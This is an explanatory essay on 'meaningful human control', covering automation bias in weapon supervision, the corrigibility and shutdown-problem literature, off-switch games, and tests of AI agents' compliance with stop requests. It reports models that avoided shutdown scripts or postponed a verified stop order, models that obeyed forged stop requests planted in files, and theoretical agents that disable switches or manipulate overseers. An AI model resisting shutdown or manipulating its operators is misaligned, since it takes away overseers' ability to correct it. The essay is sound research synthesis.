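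A follow-up study addressed part of this problem. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, did the same task. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The comparison covered only AI advice in the easier rounds, where a careful person could check the answer against a guide. It sorted the results by whether the advice was right and whether the person followed it.

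The cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 per cent of these rounds and the public in 9.0 per cent, but these rounds include ones where the advice was good. When the advice was wrong, a model that adjusted for skill, age, sex and views of AI predicted that 8.3 per cent of cadets would switch to it (95 per cent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1), against 18.2 per cent of the public (15.0 to 21.3).

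Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, which would mean a great many needless overrides, but that figure is probably much too high. Each cadet had five easy rounds, and four of the nine conditions involved AI advice, so 236 cadets should produce about 524 easy rounds with advice. The paper describes keeping only the rounds in which the AI contradicted the cadet's first answer, yet the analysis contains 516 rounds, almost the full number. It seems to count cadets as rejecting the advice when they got the right answer, heard the same answer from the AI and stuck with it.

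### What a tester could measure

These studies suggest measuring four quantities: the time a person has compared with the time a proper check takes; the share of the machine's recommendations that are wrong, *e*; the share of wrong recommendations that the person stops, *d*; and the share of right ones that the person stops, *f*. Testers should score the final decision, regardless of whether it changed, to avoid the problem in the West Point figures.

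The operator with the lamp scored zero on the difference *d* − *f*. Someone who rejected half of all proposals at random would look very independent but would also score about zero.

Approval can mean little, as an example with invented numbers shows. A targeting aid proposes 500 strikes in a month, 25 of them against the wrong target, and an officer must approve each strike before it goes ahead. In one version the officer has 20 seconds and a map for each decision, and in the other, three minutes and fresh images.

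| | 20 seconds, map | 3 minutes, images |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals stopped, of 25 | 3 (12%) | 20 (80%) |
| Valid proposals stopped, of 475 | 19 (4%) | 19 (4%) |
| *d* − *f* | 8 points | 76 points |
| Strikes carried out | 478 | 461 |
| Share approved by a person | 100% | 100% |
| Strikes on wrong targets | 22 (4.6%) | 5 (1.1%) |

With 20 seconds, the officer rejects 22 proposals and catches three errors. Rejecting 22 at random would catch one on average. In either case, a government could truthfully say that a human had approved every strike.

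Whether the 20-second officer is worth having depends on values. If a wrong strike does harm *W* and a missed valid target does harm *M*, the officer's rejections do more good than harm when

*e* *d* *W* > (1 − *e*) *f* *M*

If *e* is 0.05 and the two harms are equal, *d* must exceed 19 times *f*, which is 76 per cent, and only the officer with three minutes passes. If a wrong strike is ten times as bad as a missed target, *d* need only exceed 7.6 per cent, so both officers pass. Engineers can measure *e*, *d* and *f*, but they can't supply *W* and *M*. Many campaigners would refuse to put a dead civilian on the same scale as a missed target, though they could still use the measurements.

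Supervision of a decision aid meets the four conditions for a technical problem fairly well, without anyone having to define "meaningful". The human controls a machine's recommendation in a stated task, and *d* and *f* measure that control. Other teams can repeat a failure, as the West Point experiment more or less did with new people. Designers can compare interfaces on the same task, as Cummings and Guerlain were doing about a decade before the 2015 debates.

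The diplomatic work took a different form. Article 36's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017) proposed questions for officials who review new weapons, such as whether a commander has "sufficient information" to judge whether a system should keep operating. It acknowledged that the questions drew no clear line between enough control and too little. Testers could turn some of the questions into measurements of *d* at different time limits, but not all of them, because scoring a supervisor requires a right answer, which exists for whether an aircraft is friendly but not for judgments of proportionality.

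### Stakes and training

A reasonable objection is that none of these experiments resembles combat. The undergraduates' mistakes had no lethal consequences, and results from members of the public who could barely do the task are weak evidence about professionals. The West Point results give the objection some support, since the cadets were misled by bad advice about half as often as the public. Kahn and colleagues suspect that training made the difference but say they can't prove it. The cadets also took the test three years later, all attended one American academy, and scored 77 per cent in practice against the public's 52, although the analysis adjusted for the difference in practice scores.

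The Patriot shootdowns are the best reply to the objection. The crews faced real stakes, and the British board considered the crew that shot down the Tornado "fully trained". Their training was part of the problem because it had taught them to trust the machine. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, likewise concludes that a system's interface can contribute to automation bias even among highly trained users such as pilots. After 2003 the Army accepted that the Patriot could be wrong and taught crews to question its classifications. Yet Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar incidents still happened in operational tests, especially when events departed from the script.

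Combat stress can also push people towards the opposite mistake of overriding a machine that is right, so high stakes evidently don't guarantee good judgment about when to trust one. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew overrode it.

Field evidence is also limited, because it rarely yields a rate. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea, hours after its strike group had launched its first attack on Houthi targets in Yemen. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* attributes the shootdown to many problems, some of them systemic. The Navy released its findings a year later (The Aviationist, *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful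 Deployment*, 2025). Investigators can reconstruct one bad decision, but they can't determine from it how often the same crew would have rejected a false track.

To find that out, testers would have to plant errors in realistic exercises with working crews, and keep them rare. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people make more automation bias errors when an aid is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. An experiment in which the advice is wrong half the time may therefore overstate how well supervisors would catch errors from a reliable aid. But keeping errors rare makes tests longer, because a small sample of errors gives an imprecise result. If an officer catches 3 of 25, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 31 per cent. A tester who wanted 200 errors, at one in every 20 proposals, would need 4,000 proposals, which would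 take 200 hours at three minutes each.

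## The 2015 research priorities and the shutdown problem

In January 2015 computer scientists took up the phrase "meaningful human control" from diplomats. That month the Future of Life Institute published *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter that more than 8,000 people eventually signed, including Stephen Hawking, Geoffrey Hinton and three co-founders of DeepMind. The short letter mentions neither weapons nor human control. The phrase appears in an attached document of the same title, in which Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) listed research they wanted to see. Stuart Russell is a computer scientist at Berkeley, Daniel Dewey was then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, was president of the Future of Life Institute.

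*AI Magazine* published the document in December 2015, but a draft last updated on 23 January 2015 already has the phrase in the same places, with nearly the same wording around it. Of the passages that contain it, only the one about autonomous weapons changed much. In the January draft, the question was how armed forces could fit such weapons into their command structure so that responsibility and liability would "be distributed". In the final version, responsibility should "remain associated with specific human actors", which is closer to Article 36's demand that the people behind an attack be accountable for it.

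### One phrase, four uses

Russell and colleagues first use the phrase when they raise the legal question of how to define "meaningful human control" over weapons. They put it in quotation marks, as one would a borrowed term. They cite a law-journal article and two works by Heather Roff, whom they also thank for her feedback.

The phrase "meaningful human control" appears again in the part on computer science, this time without quotation marks. Russell and colleagues divide research on robust AI into four areas. Verification means proving a system has certain formal properties ("Did I build the system right?"). Validity means making sure a system with those properties doesn't also do things nobody wants ("Did I build the right system?"). Security means preventing deliberate tampering. Control means enabling meaningful human control over an AI system once it is running, which they paraphrase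 as "OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?"

This definition changes both what is controlled and who controls it. Article 36 wanted a commander to control an individual attack. Here the "I" is the builder, and the thing controlled can be any AI system. Someone can have one kind of control without the other. A commander can hold fire without fixing the weapon, and a programmer who can patch the weapon next week has no say in today's attack.

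Russell and colleagues come closest to requesting specific work a little later, in a passage on safety-critical systems. For some of these, "especially vehicles and weapons platforms", they think it may be desirable to retain some form of meaningful human control, with a person in the loop, on the loop or in "some other protocol". Maintaining that control, they say, will take technical work in any of these cases. The only source they cite for that work is a 2014 paper in which UNIDIR expected any new norm to come from a mainly social and political process. That paper contains good questions but nothing for an engineer to build. The reference list includes a 2000 paper on levels of automation by Raja Parasuraman and two co-authors, but nothing on the Patriot shootdowns, which would have supplied failures, and none of Mary Cummings's experiments, which would have supplied measurements. Russell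 and colleagues are more concrete about vehicles, which they recommend as a test-bed for handing control back to a person.

Finally, Russell and colleagues turn to AI that might one day surpass people at most cognitive tasks. They report an argument that meaningful human control will often be harder to maintain over very capable systems. If a system picks the actions that best complete its task, it will tend to avoid anything that would prevent this, such as being switched off or given a different task. They call systems without this tendency corrigible and describe research on them as "tractable and useful".

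In *Future of Life Institute funding study of meaningful human control*, Article 36 read the priorities as covering how to keep meaningful human control over autonomous weapons. That reading is right about the legal question and the short-term call, but the long-term passage isn't specifically about weapons, and it is the passage that led to a line of mathematical research.

### A button worth exactly the right amount

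Russell and colleagues took the term "corrigible" from *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015). Three of its four authors worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of highly capable AI. MIRI had announced the paper in a post titled *New paper* (2014), three months before the open letter, so the idea predates the priorities document. *Corrigibility* doesn't use the phrase "meaningful human control".

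Soares and colleagues define a corrigible agent as one that at least tolerates its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It doesn't try to manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least to report the damage, and it preserves the programmers' ability to correct or shut down the system and any new agents it builds.

They studied one part of this, the shutdown problem, in a small model. The agent acts, the programmers either press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. The agent always chooses what scores highest on its utility function, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome. Soares and colleagues wanted a utility function that meets five requirements:

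1. The agent shuts down when someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to cause the press.
4. It builds other agents only if they obey the button too.
5. Otherwise it pursues its normal goal.

The second and third requirements are in tension, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose finishing the task is worth 100 to the agent, there is a 30 per cent chance that the programmers press the button, and disabling it carries a penalty of 5. If shutting down is worth 0, leaving the button alone yields 0.7 × 100 = 70 on average and disabling it yields 95, so the agent disables it. Raising the value of shutdown to 200 removes that incentive but creates a worse one. Leaving the button alone now yields 70 + 60 = 130, while getting someone to press it for certain yields 200. Soares and colleagues point out that such an agent might do deliberate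 harm to frighten its programmers into pressing it. With these numbers, any value for shutdown between about 83 and 100 removes both incentives, but the range narrows as the penalty for disabling the button shrinks. With no penalty, only a value of exactly 100 would remove both.

The value of finishing the task keeps changing as the agent learns and acts, so a fixed number won't do. A technique called utility indifference, due to the paper's fourth author, Stuart Armstrong, adjusts it automatically. If *U*<sub>N</sub> is the normal utility and *U*<sub>S</sub> rewards shutting down, the agent gets *U*<sub>N</sub> when nobody presses and *U*<sub>S</sub> + *f*(*a*) when somebody does, where *a* is its first action and

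*f*(*a*) = E[*U*<sub>N</sub> | no press, *a*] − E[*U*<sub>S</sub> | press, *a*]

When the shutdown button is pressed, the correction gives the agent as much utility as it expected from continuing. The agent will then shut down on command, and it won't give up any utility to make the press more or less likely.

Soares and colleagues found two faults in their version of this. In the first, a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so watching the toss is worth 5 on average. But the agent can also build a small arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then goes unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the formula assigns a value of 10 whichever way the coin lands. The agent therefore behaves as if arranging to be switched off after tails could prevent tails.

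The other fault seems harder to repair. For example, an agent running a building site has to write software for the heavy machinery. If software that ignores the shutdown button takes even slightly fewer resources to write, the agent will write that, because the correction term compensates it for any loss from a shutdown. When someone pressed the button, the agent would stop but the machinery would keep running.

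They also rejected the obvious fix of penalising deception. An agent with a reason to mislead its programmers would search for ways to do so that the penalty didn't cover, and they thought it unwise to build something that runs such a search at all. They concluded that the problem remained "wide-open".

Funding followed this long-term use of the phrase. According to *AI Researcher Benja Fallenstein* (Kumar, 2016), the Future of Life Institute recommended $250,000 for MIRI under the programme that also funded Roff. In its abstract, MIRI cites the priorities document and promises better toy models of corrigible agents.

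### The off-switch game

Soares and colleagues had also considered making an agent uncertain about its goal, so that it would look to people for guidance, but had found this unsatisfactory. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) based its solution on that idea. Russell was a co-author, and the Future of Life Institute was among the funders.

The game has two players, a human and a robot, and the robot is considering one action. It can act at once, bypassing the human, for a payoff of *U*. It can switch itself off, for a payoff of 0. Or it can defer, by announcing the action and waiting for the human to either allow it, for *U*, or switch the robot off, for 0. The players share a goal, because the robot aims to maximise the human's utility. But only the human knows *U*, and the robot has only a probability distribution over its possible values.

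Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot acts at once, it gets an average of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4, which is better than switching off. If it defers to a human who never errs, the human allows the good action and blocks the bad one, so the average rises to 0.8 × 10 = 8. The robot therefore does better by letting the human switch it off, even without a special reward for doing so.

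Now let the human make the wrong choice with probability *ε*, whichever kind of action it is. Deferring then yields

8(1 − *ε*) − 4*ε* = 8 − 12*ε*

| Human's error rate | Value of deferring | Value of acting at once | Robot's best move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 4 | Defer |
| 25% | 5 | 4 | Defer |
| 33.3% | 4 | 4 | Either |
| 40% | 3.2 | 4 | Act |

A robot designed only to do what is best for a human will disable its off switch if that human errs 40 per cent of the time.

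Whether the robot should defer depends as much on its own confidence as on the human's skill. If it is certain that the action is worth +10, it loses by deferring to anyone who ever makes a mistake. At 99 per cent confidence, it should defer only if the human errs less than about 2 per cent of the time. The calculations are the same even if the confidence is unfounded. This is roughly what worried Soares and colleagues. The robot's uncertainty helps people correct errors that it considers possible, but it doesn't help with a mistake in how the robot forms its beliefs about what people want.

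Instead of the flat error rate above, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a "noisily rational" human, who makes big mistakes less often than small ones. The human allows an action worth *U* with probability 1/(1 + e<sup>−*U*/*β*</sup>), where a larger *β* means a less reliable human. With *β* set to 10, the human blocks the good action 27 per cent of the time but allows the bad one only 12 per cent of the time, and deferring is worth about 5.4.

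"The Off-Switch Game" argues that a robot should not always defer to people. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone should not give the child an off switch. Designers also can't simply make a robot as uncertain as possible about what people want. In the paper's simulations, a robot with more uncertainty than the evidence justified was easier to switch off but less useful, and the loss in usefulness grew with the number of actions it had to choose from.

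### What the person at the switch knows

The off-switch game captures one part of meaningful human control, the power to intervene, and shows when a machine has reason to leave that power intact. It leaves out information, context and accountability. The human in the game knows what the action is worth before answering and can take as long as necessary, whereas the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide and was working from a misleading label. The game supplies the action's value as a number, but a commander has to work it out from what surrounds the target, and lawyers may dispute the result. In the game, nobody is accountable if the action turns out to be worth −20.

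The number also measures value to the person at the switch. If that person wants to bomb a clinic, the strike counts as +10 and the robot has an incentive to wait for approval. Nayebi (2026), restating Soares and colleagues' requirements, presents corrigibility as a more "universally neutral" target than the whole of human values. That neutrality lets engineers work on the switch without first agreeing on ethics. It leaves much of the campaigners' problem unsolved, because a perfectly corrigible weapon would also obey a war criminal.

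Even as a theory of intervention, the game requires little of the human. The robot should defer under the same condition that makes a supervising officer do more good than harm, *e* *d* *W* > (1 − *e*) *f* *M*, where *d* and *f* are the shares of wrong and right proposals that the officer stops. With *e* = 0.2, *W* = 20 and *M* = 10, the robot should defer to anyone who stops wrong proposals at more than twice the rate of right ones. The imaginary officer with 20 seconds and a map stopped 12 per cent of wrong proposals and 4 per cent of right ones. Deferring to that officer is worth 4.16, compared with 4 for acting alone, so the robot would leave the switch in place even though 88 per cent of wrong proposals would go ahead. The operator with the lamp stops nothing, so the robot gets 4 whether or not it defers.

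*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), by Garber, Subramani and colleagues, again including Russell, drops the assumption that the human knows everything the robot knows. In its main example, an assistant has code that will delete some files. The user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows which version the code suits. All four combinations are equally likely.

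| | Code for old version | Code for new version |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks first, the user's best policy is to refuse on 1.0 and accept on 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. The pair averages 1.75 if the assistant instead runs old-version code without asking, because the worst outcome is −1, and asks only about new-version code, which can crash the computer. The assistant then bypasses the user half the time, even though the user is perfectly rational and the assistant's only goal is to help.

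If either side could tell the other everything it had seen, the better-informed one could safely decide alone. Partial remedies are less dependable. Garber and colleagues proved that giving the human more information can, in some games, make the assistant defer less. A better display may therefore not be enough, although their model covers only a single decision.

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, came closest to joining the two halves of the 2015 document. They cite it among the research agendas that made corrigibility a goal, and they treat control as a joint property of the machine and a particular person. Their standard, "shutdown instructability", has three conditions. The machine must stop when told to. The person must be vigilant, which means telling it to stop whenever continuing looks worse than stopping, given the information available. Stopping must never leave the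 person worse off than a neutral baseline, so that the machine can't avoid shutdown by becoming indispensable. They proved that when all three conditions hold, the machine does no harm on average.

The words "on the information available" weaken the second condition. Suppose the operator with the lamp knows only that, when the lamp is lit, the strike is worth +10 in 80 per cent of cases and −20 in the rest. Carrying on always looks better than stopping, so this operator counts as vigilant without ever stopping a strike. Article 36 would say that the operator needs to know more. Carey and Everitt note that better information allows a vigilant person to stop the machine less often, but they set no minimum for how much information the person must have.

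### Shutdown in theory and in tests, 2025 and 2026

Nobody has yet found a general solution to the shutdown problem, and *The Veto Variable* (2026) still treats designing an agent that stays indifferent to correction as unsolved. The paper also describes a more hopeful view held by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. He argues that training that rewards deference could make corrigibility self-reinforcing, so that a roughly corrigible system would tend to become more corrigible. No result has settled whether he is right.

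The philosopher Elliott Thornley has pursued a different design. In 2024 he proved that an agent satisfying six assumptions about its preferences and planning will reliably try to prevent a shutdown if it expects to do better by continuing, and to cause one if it expects to do worse. He proposes training agents to have preferences only between futures of the same length, so that they have no reason to prolong their own operation. In 2026 he and several colleagues reported that small agents trained this way in grid puzzles scored close to the maximum on the team's measures of usefulness and neutrality.

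Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that Thornley's proposal makes an agent less useful. In one puzzle, an agent has two moves in which to collect coins, or five if it steps on a button first. An ordinary agent learns to step on the button, but Thornley's agent does so only about half the time, however many coins the extra moves would bring. Thorstad also doubts that the danger is as great as the theorems suggest, because a request to stop is evidence that something is wrong, and an agent that cared about people would take it seriously. This argument uses the same reasoning as the off-switch game and depends on the agent caring about people.

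Experiments have produced more definite results than the theory. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 AI models a list of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut them down. According to Thorstad, three of the most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided the shutdown and went on solving problems between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. An explicit instruction to comply reduced this to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that the resistance disappeared in three leading models when the instructions explained how to shut down. Confusion about conflicting orders may therefore account for much of the resistance. That would make the fault easier to repair, but until it is repaired, an operator's stop command could still fail.

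*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent test. The researchers took recorded sessions of AI agents doing programming work, inserted a request to stop, and recorded what each model did next. They ran 63,000 tests, covering every combination of seven models, 150 tasks or sessions, six wordings of the request and ten points at which to insert it. The models could check a digital signature to see whether the request came from the authorised operator. The models failed to comply in 0.8, 3.6 and 1.4 per cent of cases on the three sets of tasks.

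Biyani and colleagues also ran a smaller set of tests with no signature to check. Separately, they planted forged stop requests in files and query results that the models read while working, where the right response was to carry on. These are the results on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks:

| Model | Defied a real request, signature available | Defied a real request, no signature | Obeyed a planted request, of 32 |
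|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |

Gemini looks very obedient if only the real requests are counted. But it also stopped for 26 of the 32 forged ones, and an enemy could switch off a weapon that did the same. The forgeries were few and all used the same wording, so the exact ranking is unreliable, but they show why a test needs both real and forged requests, just as a test of a human supervisor needs both right and wrong proposals. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) makes the same distinction between a corrigible agent, which defers to legitimate authority, and a submissive one, which follows anybody. It describes building agents that defer to the right people and still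 refuse misuse as another unsolved problem.

A signature check helped most models a good deal, but some failures remained. In the sessions taken from real developers' work, 61 per cent of the failures came after the model had checked the signature and found it valid. Kimi, for example, verified one request and then postponed the shutdown because its fix was "complete and unsubmitted". It also treated a warning that the budget was nearly spent as a reason to hurry, even though the warning came with an order to stop.

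Compliance with a stop request meets all four conditions for a technical problem. Biyani and colleagues specify the agent and the request, count the failures, and have released their code so that others can repeat the tests. Their comparison with and without signatures shows that different methods can be compared on the same measure. But compliance with a stop request is much narrower than Russell and colleagues' "meaningful human control over an AI system". The test scores the machine's reply and doesn't measure whether the person who sent the request had good grounds for it, or would have known when to send one. It also starts only when the request arrives, so an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking it to stop would score as fully compliant, as Biyani and colleagues acknowledge.

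## Heather Roff's grant on autonomous weapons

Research on shutdown soon had little to do with weapons, but in 2015 the Future of Life Institute also paid for a project on the campaigners' own question. After the institute published an open letter that January, the technology entrepreneur Elon Musk committed $10 million to research on keeping AI beneficial. Nearly 300 applicants competed for grants, according to the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, and the institute chose 37 teams to share about $7 million. Part of that money came from the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker. The institute planned to spend another $4 million on whichever areas proved most promising.

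Most of the winners proposed work in computer science, such as programs that learn people's preferences or explain their own decisions. Heather Roff, a political scientist then at the University of Denver, proposed working with Article 36 to study meaningful human control of autonomous weapons. The institute recommended $136,918 for her project, about 2 per cent of the total. One other successful proposal, by Paul Christiano, used the phrase "meaningful human control".

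*Lethal Autonomous Weapons, Artificial Intelligence and Meaningful Human Control*, the Future of Life Institute's page on Roff's grant, lists three questions: which values "meaningful human control" protects, what rules should guide the design of weapons "both in software and hardware", and how existing weapons combine autonomy with human control. The second question was one for engineers. Roff promised academic publications, policy briefs, a free database of "semi-autonomous" weapons, and discussions among computer scientists, roboticists, ethicists, lawyers and diplomats. Article 36 would pass the results on to the diplomats.

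### Four elements and three layers

In April 2016, Roff and Richard Moyes published the main result, *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, which offered a framework to diplomats at that year's CCW meeting. The paper starts from the premises that Article 36, the group Moyes ran, had set out in 2013. Roff and Moyes then ask what gives people control over technology in general and name four elements.

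1. The technology is predictable, reliable and transparent. It behaves as expected within known limits. It rarely fails, and when it does, it "degrades gracefully", which means that a fault doesn't turn into a catastrophe. Its users can find out what it is trying to do and why.
2. The user has accurate information about the outcome sought, the technology and the context.
3. A person starts the process while that information is still relevant, and there is a way to intervene in time.
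4. Identifiable people are accountable, and they know beforehand that they will face consequences.

For the third element, Roff and Moyes want a human to start the process, but they allow the intervention to come from "another system, process, or human", and they say that "timely" could mean anything from picoseconds to days. An automatic cut-off would therefore count as intervention. An engineer might welcome this, since no person can react in a millisecond, but it allows a machine to supply part of what the framework calls human control.

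Roff and Moyes then divide the elements into three layers, covering the periods before, during and after the use of force. The first layer covers design, purchasing and training, and addresses engineers most directly. Here they ask how computer scientists, roboticists and weapons makers can design for human control when parts of a system will operate beyond anyone's physical reach. Most of their answer concerns the responsibilities of scientists. They cite the manifesto against nuclear weapons that Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein issued in 1955, and the biologists who halted research on recombinant DNA in the 1970s because they feared its possible consequences. They also doubt that designers would take up the task without outside pressure, and concede that nobody had yet agreed on what form of control designers should build in, which left the grant's question about rules for software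 and hardware open.

In the second layer, a commander weighs what a weapon is likely to do in a particular place against the risk of unwanted results. The third layer is accountability. Under existing law, commanders are responsible for failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes only if they had "effective control" over those subordinates. If nobody controls a weapon, a rule like this might excuse everyone. Roff and Moyes would avoid this by treating weapons as tools, so that whoever uses one is responsible for it. Roff had also compared advanced autonomous weapons to the marine mammals that navies use to find mines. A handler who fails to train an animal properly can be guilty of dereliction of duty, even though nobody can fully predict what the animal will do.

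### Attack by attack

Armed forces distinguish three levels of military action. Units fight particular engagements at the tactical level, commanders combine engagements into campaigns at the operational level, and leaders set the aims of the war at the strategic level. Roff and Moyes hold that meaningful human control has to exist at the tactical level, whatever happens above it. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

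1. The law of war addresses people. A machine can search for the heat pattern of an armoured vehicle, but it isn't applying a legal rule when it does so.
2. The precautions that the law requires in each attack therefore fall to people, who must judge the attack and be able to act on that judgment.
3. Control has to exist at the lowest level where the law requires such a judgment, which is the tactical one. Orders from a general who is running a campaign can't take its place.

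In a companion paper for Article 36, Moyes explained that someone who judged only the whole operation might approve it for its overall results, even though some of the actions within it would be illegal on their own. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an operation of 100 strikes will destroy an enemy's air defences and is expected to kill 20 civilians. A leader might reasonably find that proportionate. But if 15 of those deaths would come from two strikes on unimportant radars, a commander who judged each strike separately would call those two off.

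The weak point is again the word "attack". Roff and Moyes acknowledge that its limits "are not defined in practical terms". Moyes gives the example of a group of fighting vehicles. If they are in a bounded area that the commander knows about, striking all of them might reasonably count as one attack. As they spread out, the commander knows less about what is around each vehicle, and the law does not specify when a single judgment stops being enough.

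The framework is somewhat circular. Roff and Moyes want the requirement of human control to keep the concept of an attack from expanding, but they state the requirement in terms of attacks, so a government could comply by calling a two-day hunt across a province one attack. They saw this danger, so they wanted states to accept the requirement first. A state that had endorsed human control over each attack might then be embarrassed to defend a two-day attack. That plan is sensible for a negotiation, but a test engineer needs to know when an attack starts and ends before measuring anything about it.

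### What engineers could measure

Roff and Moyes describe the elements as working tools and say that the decision about which weapons to permit "will be political, rather than purely technical". Each element comes with the word "sufficient", and they admit that sufficiency may be hard to specify in detail. But engineers could measure quite a lot before anyone settled what was sufficient. The measures in this table are illustrations and do not come from the framework:

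| Element | What engineers could measure | What remains a political choice |
|---|---|---|
| Predictability | Share of trials in which the weapon strikes only what its user expected | How many surprises are tolerable |
| Reliability | Failures per thousand launches, and the share of failures that end safely | The acceptable failure rate |
| Transparency | How often trained users correctly predict the weapon's next action | How well users must understand it |
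| Information | How often the user's picture of the area at launch is still right at impact | How much a commander must know to make a legal judgment |
| Timely intervention | Time needed to stop the weapon, compared with the time to impact | Whether a machine may do the stopping |
| Accountability | Whether records show who made each decision | Who should answer, and with what penalty |

The information element comes closest to a formula. Moyes argues that, in equally complex surroundings, a larger area or a longer duration always means less control, because people and objects come and go and the commander's aims may change. He adds that a large area of sea may still be easier to understand than a small area of land. Suppose that civilian vehicles enter an area at random, at an average rate of *r* per square kilometre per hour. The chance that none has entered an area *A* after a time *t*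 is

*P* = e<sup>−*rAt*</sup>

At a rate of 0.05 on land, the chance that the commander's picture is still right is about 97 per cent for 4 square kilometres and ten minutes. Over two hours it falls to 67 per cent, and for 400 square kilometres over two hours it is practically zero. If traffic at sea is a hundred times sparser, a weapon could search 400 square kilometres for ten minutes with the same 97 per cent chance. These rates are invented, and a real model would count only vehicles near a possible target. Surveillance teams could estimate *r* for a given area, and rival sensors could be compared on how well they keep the picture up to date.

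The framework gives no way to trade one element against another. For example, it can't be used to compare control over a shell, which is predictable but can't be called back, with control over a loitering drone, which may be less predictable but lets an operator abort its attack. Moyes holds that every element has its own minimum, though he asks for a means of intervention mainly in weapons that operate over longer periods. His position therefore leaves room for the thrown rock, an example Horowitz and Scharre had used against stricter standards. But separate minimums don't help a designer who must choose between making a weapon more predictable and making it easier to stop.

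### Coding 284 weapons

Roff's database had a more practical origin. Diplomats at the CCW kept returning to two or three examples, such as the Harpy and an American gun that shoots down rockets and mortar shells, and the Red Cross had asked for information about the weapons states already used. According to Kumar, Roff started with the five largest arms exporters (the United States, Russia, China, Germany and France). She took the main manufacturers in each, looked up the weapons those countries had deployed, and used public sources to code 284 systems on about 20 variables.

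A set of slides from the project, Roff and Moyes (2017), *Lethal Autonomous Weapons, Artificial Intelligence and Meaningful Human Control*, lists 15 key variables. For 14 of them the code is simply 1 if the weapon has the capability and 0 if it doesn't. Roff combined most of the variables into three indices:

- Self-mobility covers moving, navigating, homing in on something and persisting in an area.
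- Self-direction covers identifying targets, telling target images apart, ranking targets and acquiring them.
- Self-determination covers deciding to engage, sharing information automatically, setting goals, changing those goals and learning.

Each index is a weighted sum, scaled so that the highest possible score is 1. If *x*<sub>i</sub> is the code for a capability and *w*<sub>i</sub> is its weight, then

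index = Σ*w*<sub>i</sub>*x*<sub>i</sub> / Σ*w*<sub>i</sub>

Article 36's *Artificial intelligence in weapons systems and meaningful human control* (2016) names Brimstone, the British missile that looks for a stored radar signature, as one of the systems in the study. With equal weights, one might code it like this (an illustration, not Roff's own entry):

| Index | Coded 1 | Coded 0 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
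| Self-mobility | Mobility, navigation, homing | Persistence | 0.75 |
| Self-direction | Target identification, image discrimination, acquisition | Ranking | 0.75 |
| Self-determination | Engagement decision | Information sharing, goal setting, goal changing, learning | 0.20 |

A second coder might object that a radar signature isn't an image, which would lower self-direction to 0.5. Coders can manage disagreements like this by writing down a rule and checking how often they agree.

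A more serious problem is that the scores depend little on the issue that divided the diplomats. If the manufacturer changed Brimstone to require a person's permission before every strike, its self-determination score would drop from 0.2 to 0 and its other scores would stay the same. If Brimstone stayed the same but the rules of engagement required someone to watch each missile until impact, as they did in Afghanistan, no score would change. None of the 15 variables directly records what an operator knows or whether anybody can call off the attack. The indices describe the machine, although the grant was meant, according to its summary, to clarify how autonomous functions "are kept under human control".

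Even the engagement decision is hard to code. In a talk at Oxford, *The Ontology of Autonomy for Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Roff distinguished selecting a target from detecting one. She suggested that a purely defensive gun, which reacts only to an incoming shell or missile, isn't selecting anything, because someone else made the selection earlier. On that view a Phalanx doesn't decide to engage, but under the Pentagon's definition it selects and engages targets by itself. A coder would have to choose between these views before entering a 1 or a 0.

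In the same talk Roff rejected the engineers' ten-level scale of automation, whose middle levels she considered rather arbitrary. She preferred to think of autonomy as emerging when enough capabilities come together, as grains of sand eventually make a pile. The indices don't capture this because they are weighted sums, in which adding the ability to learn raises the score by the same amount whether or not the weapon can also choose its targets. The slides present the scores more modestly, as a way to show trends and relative differences.

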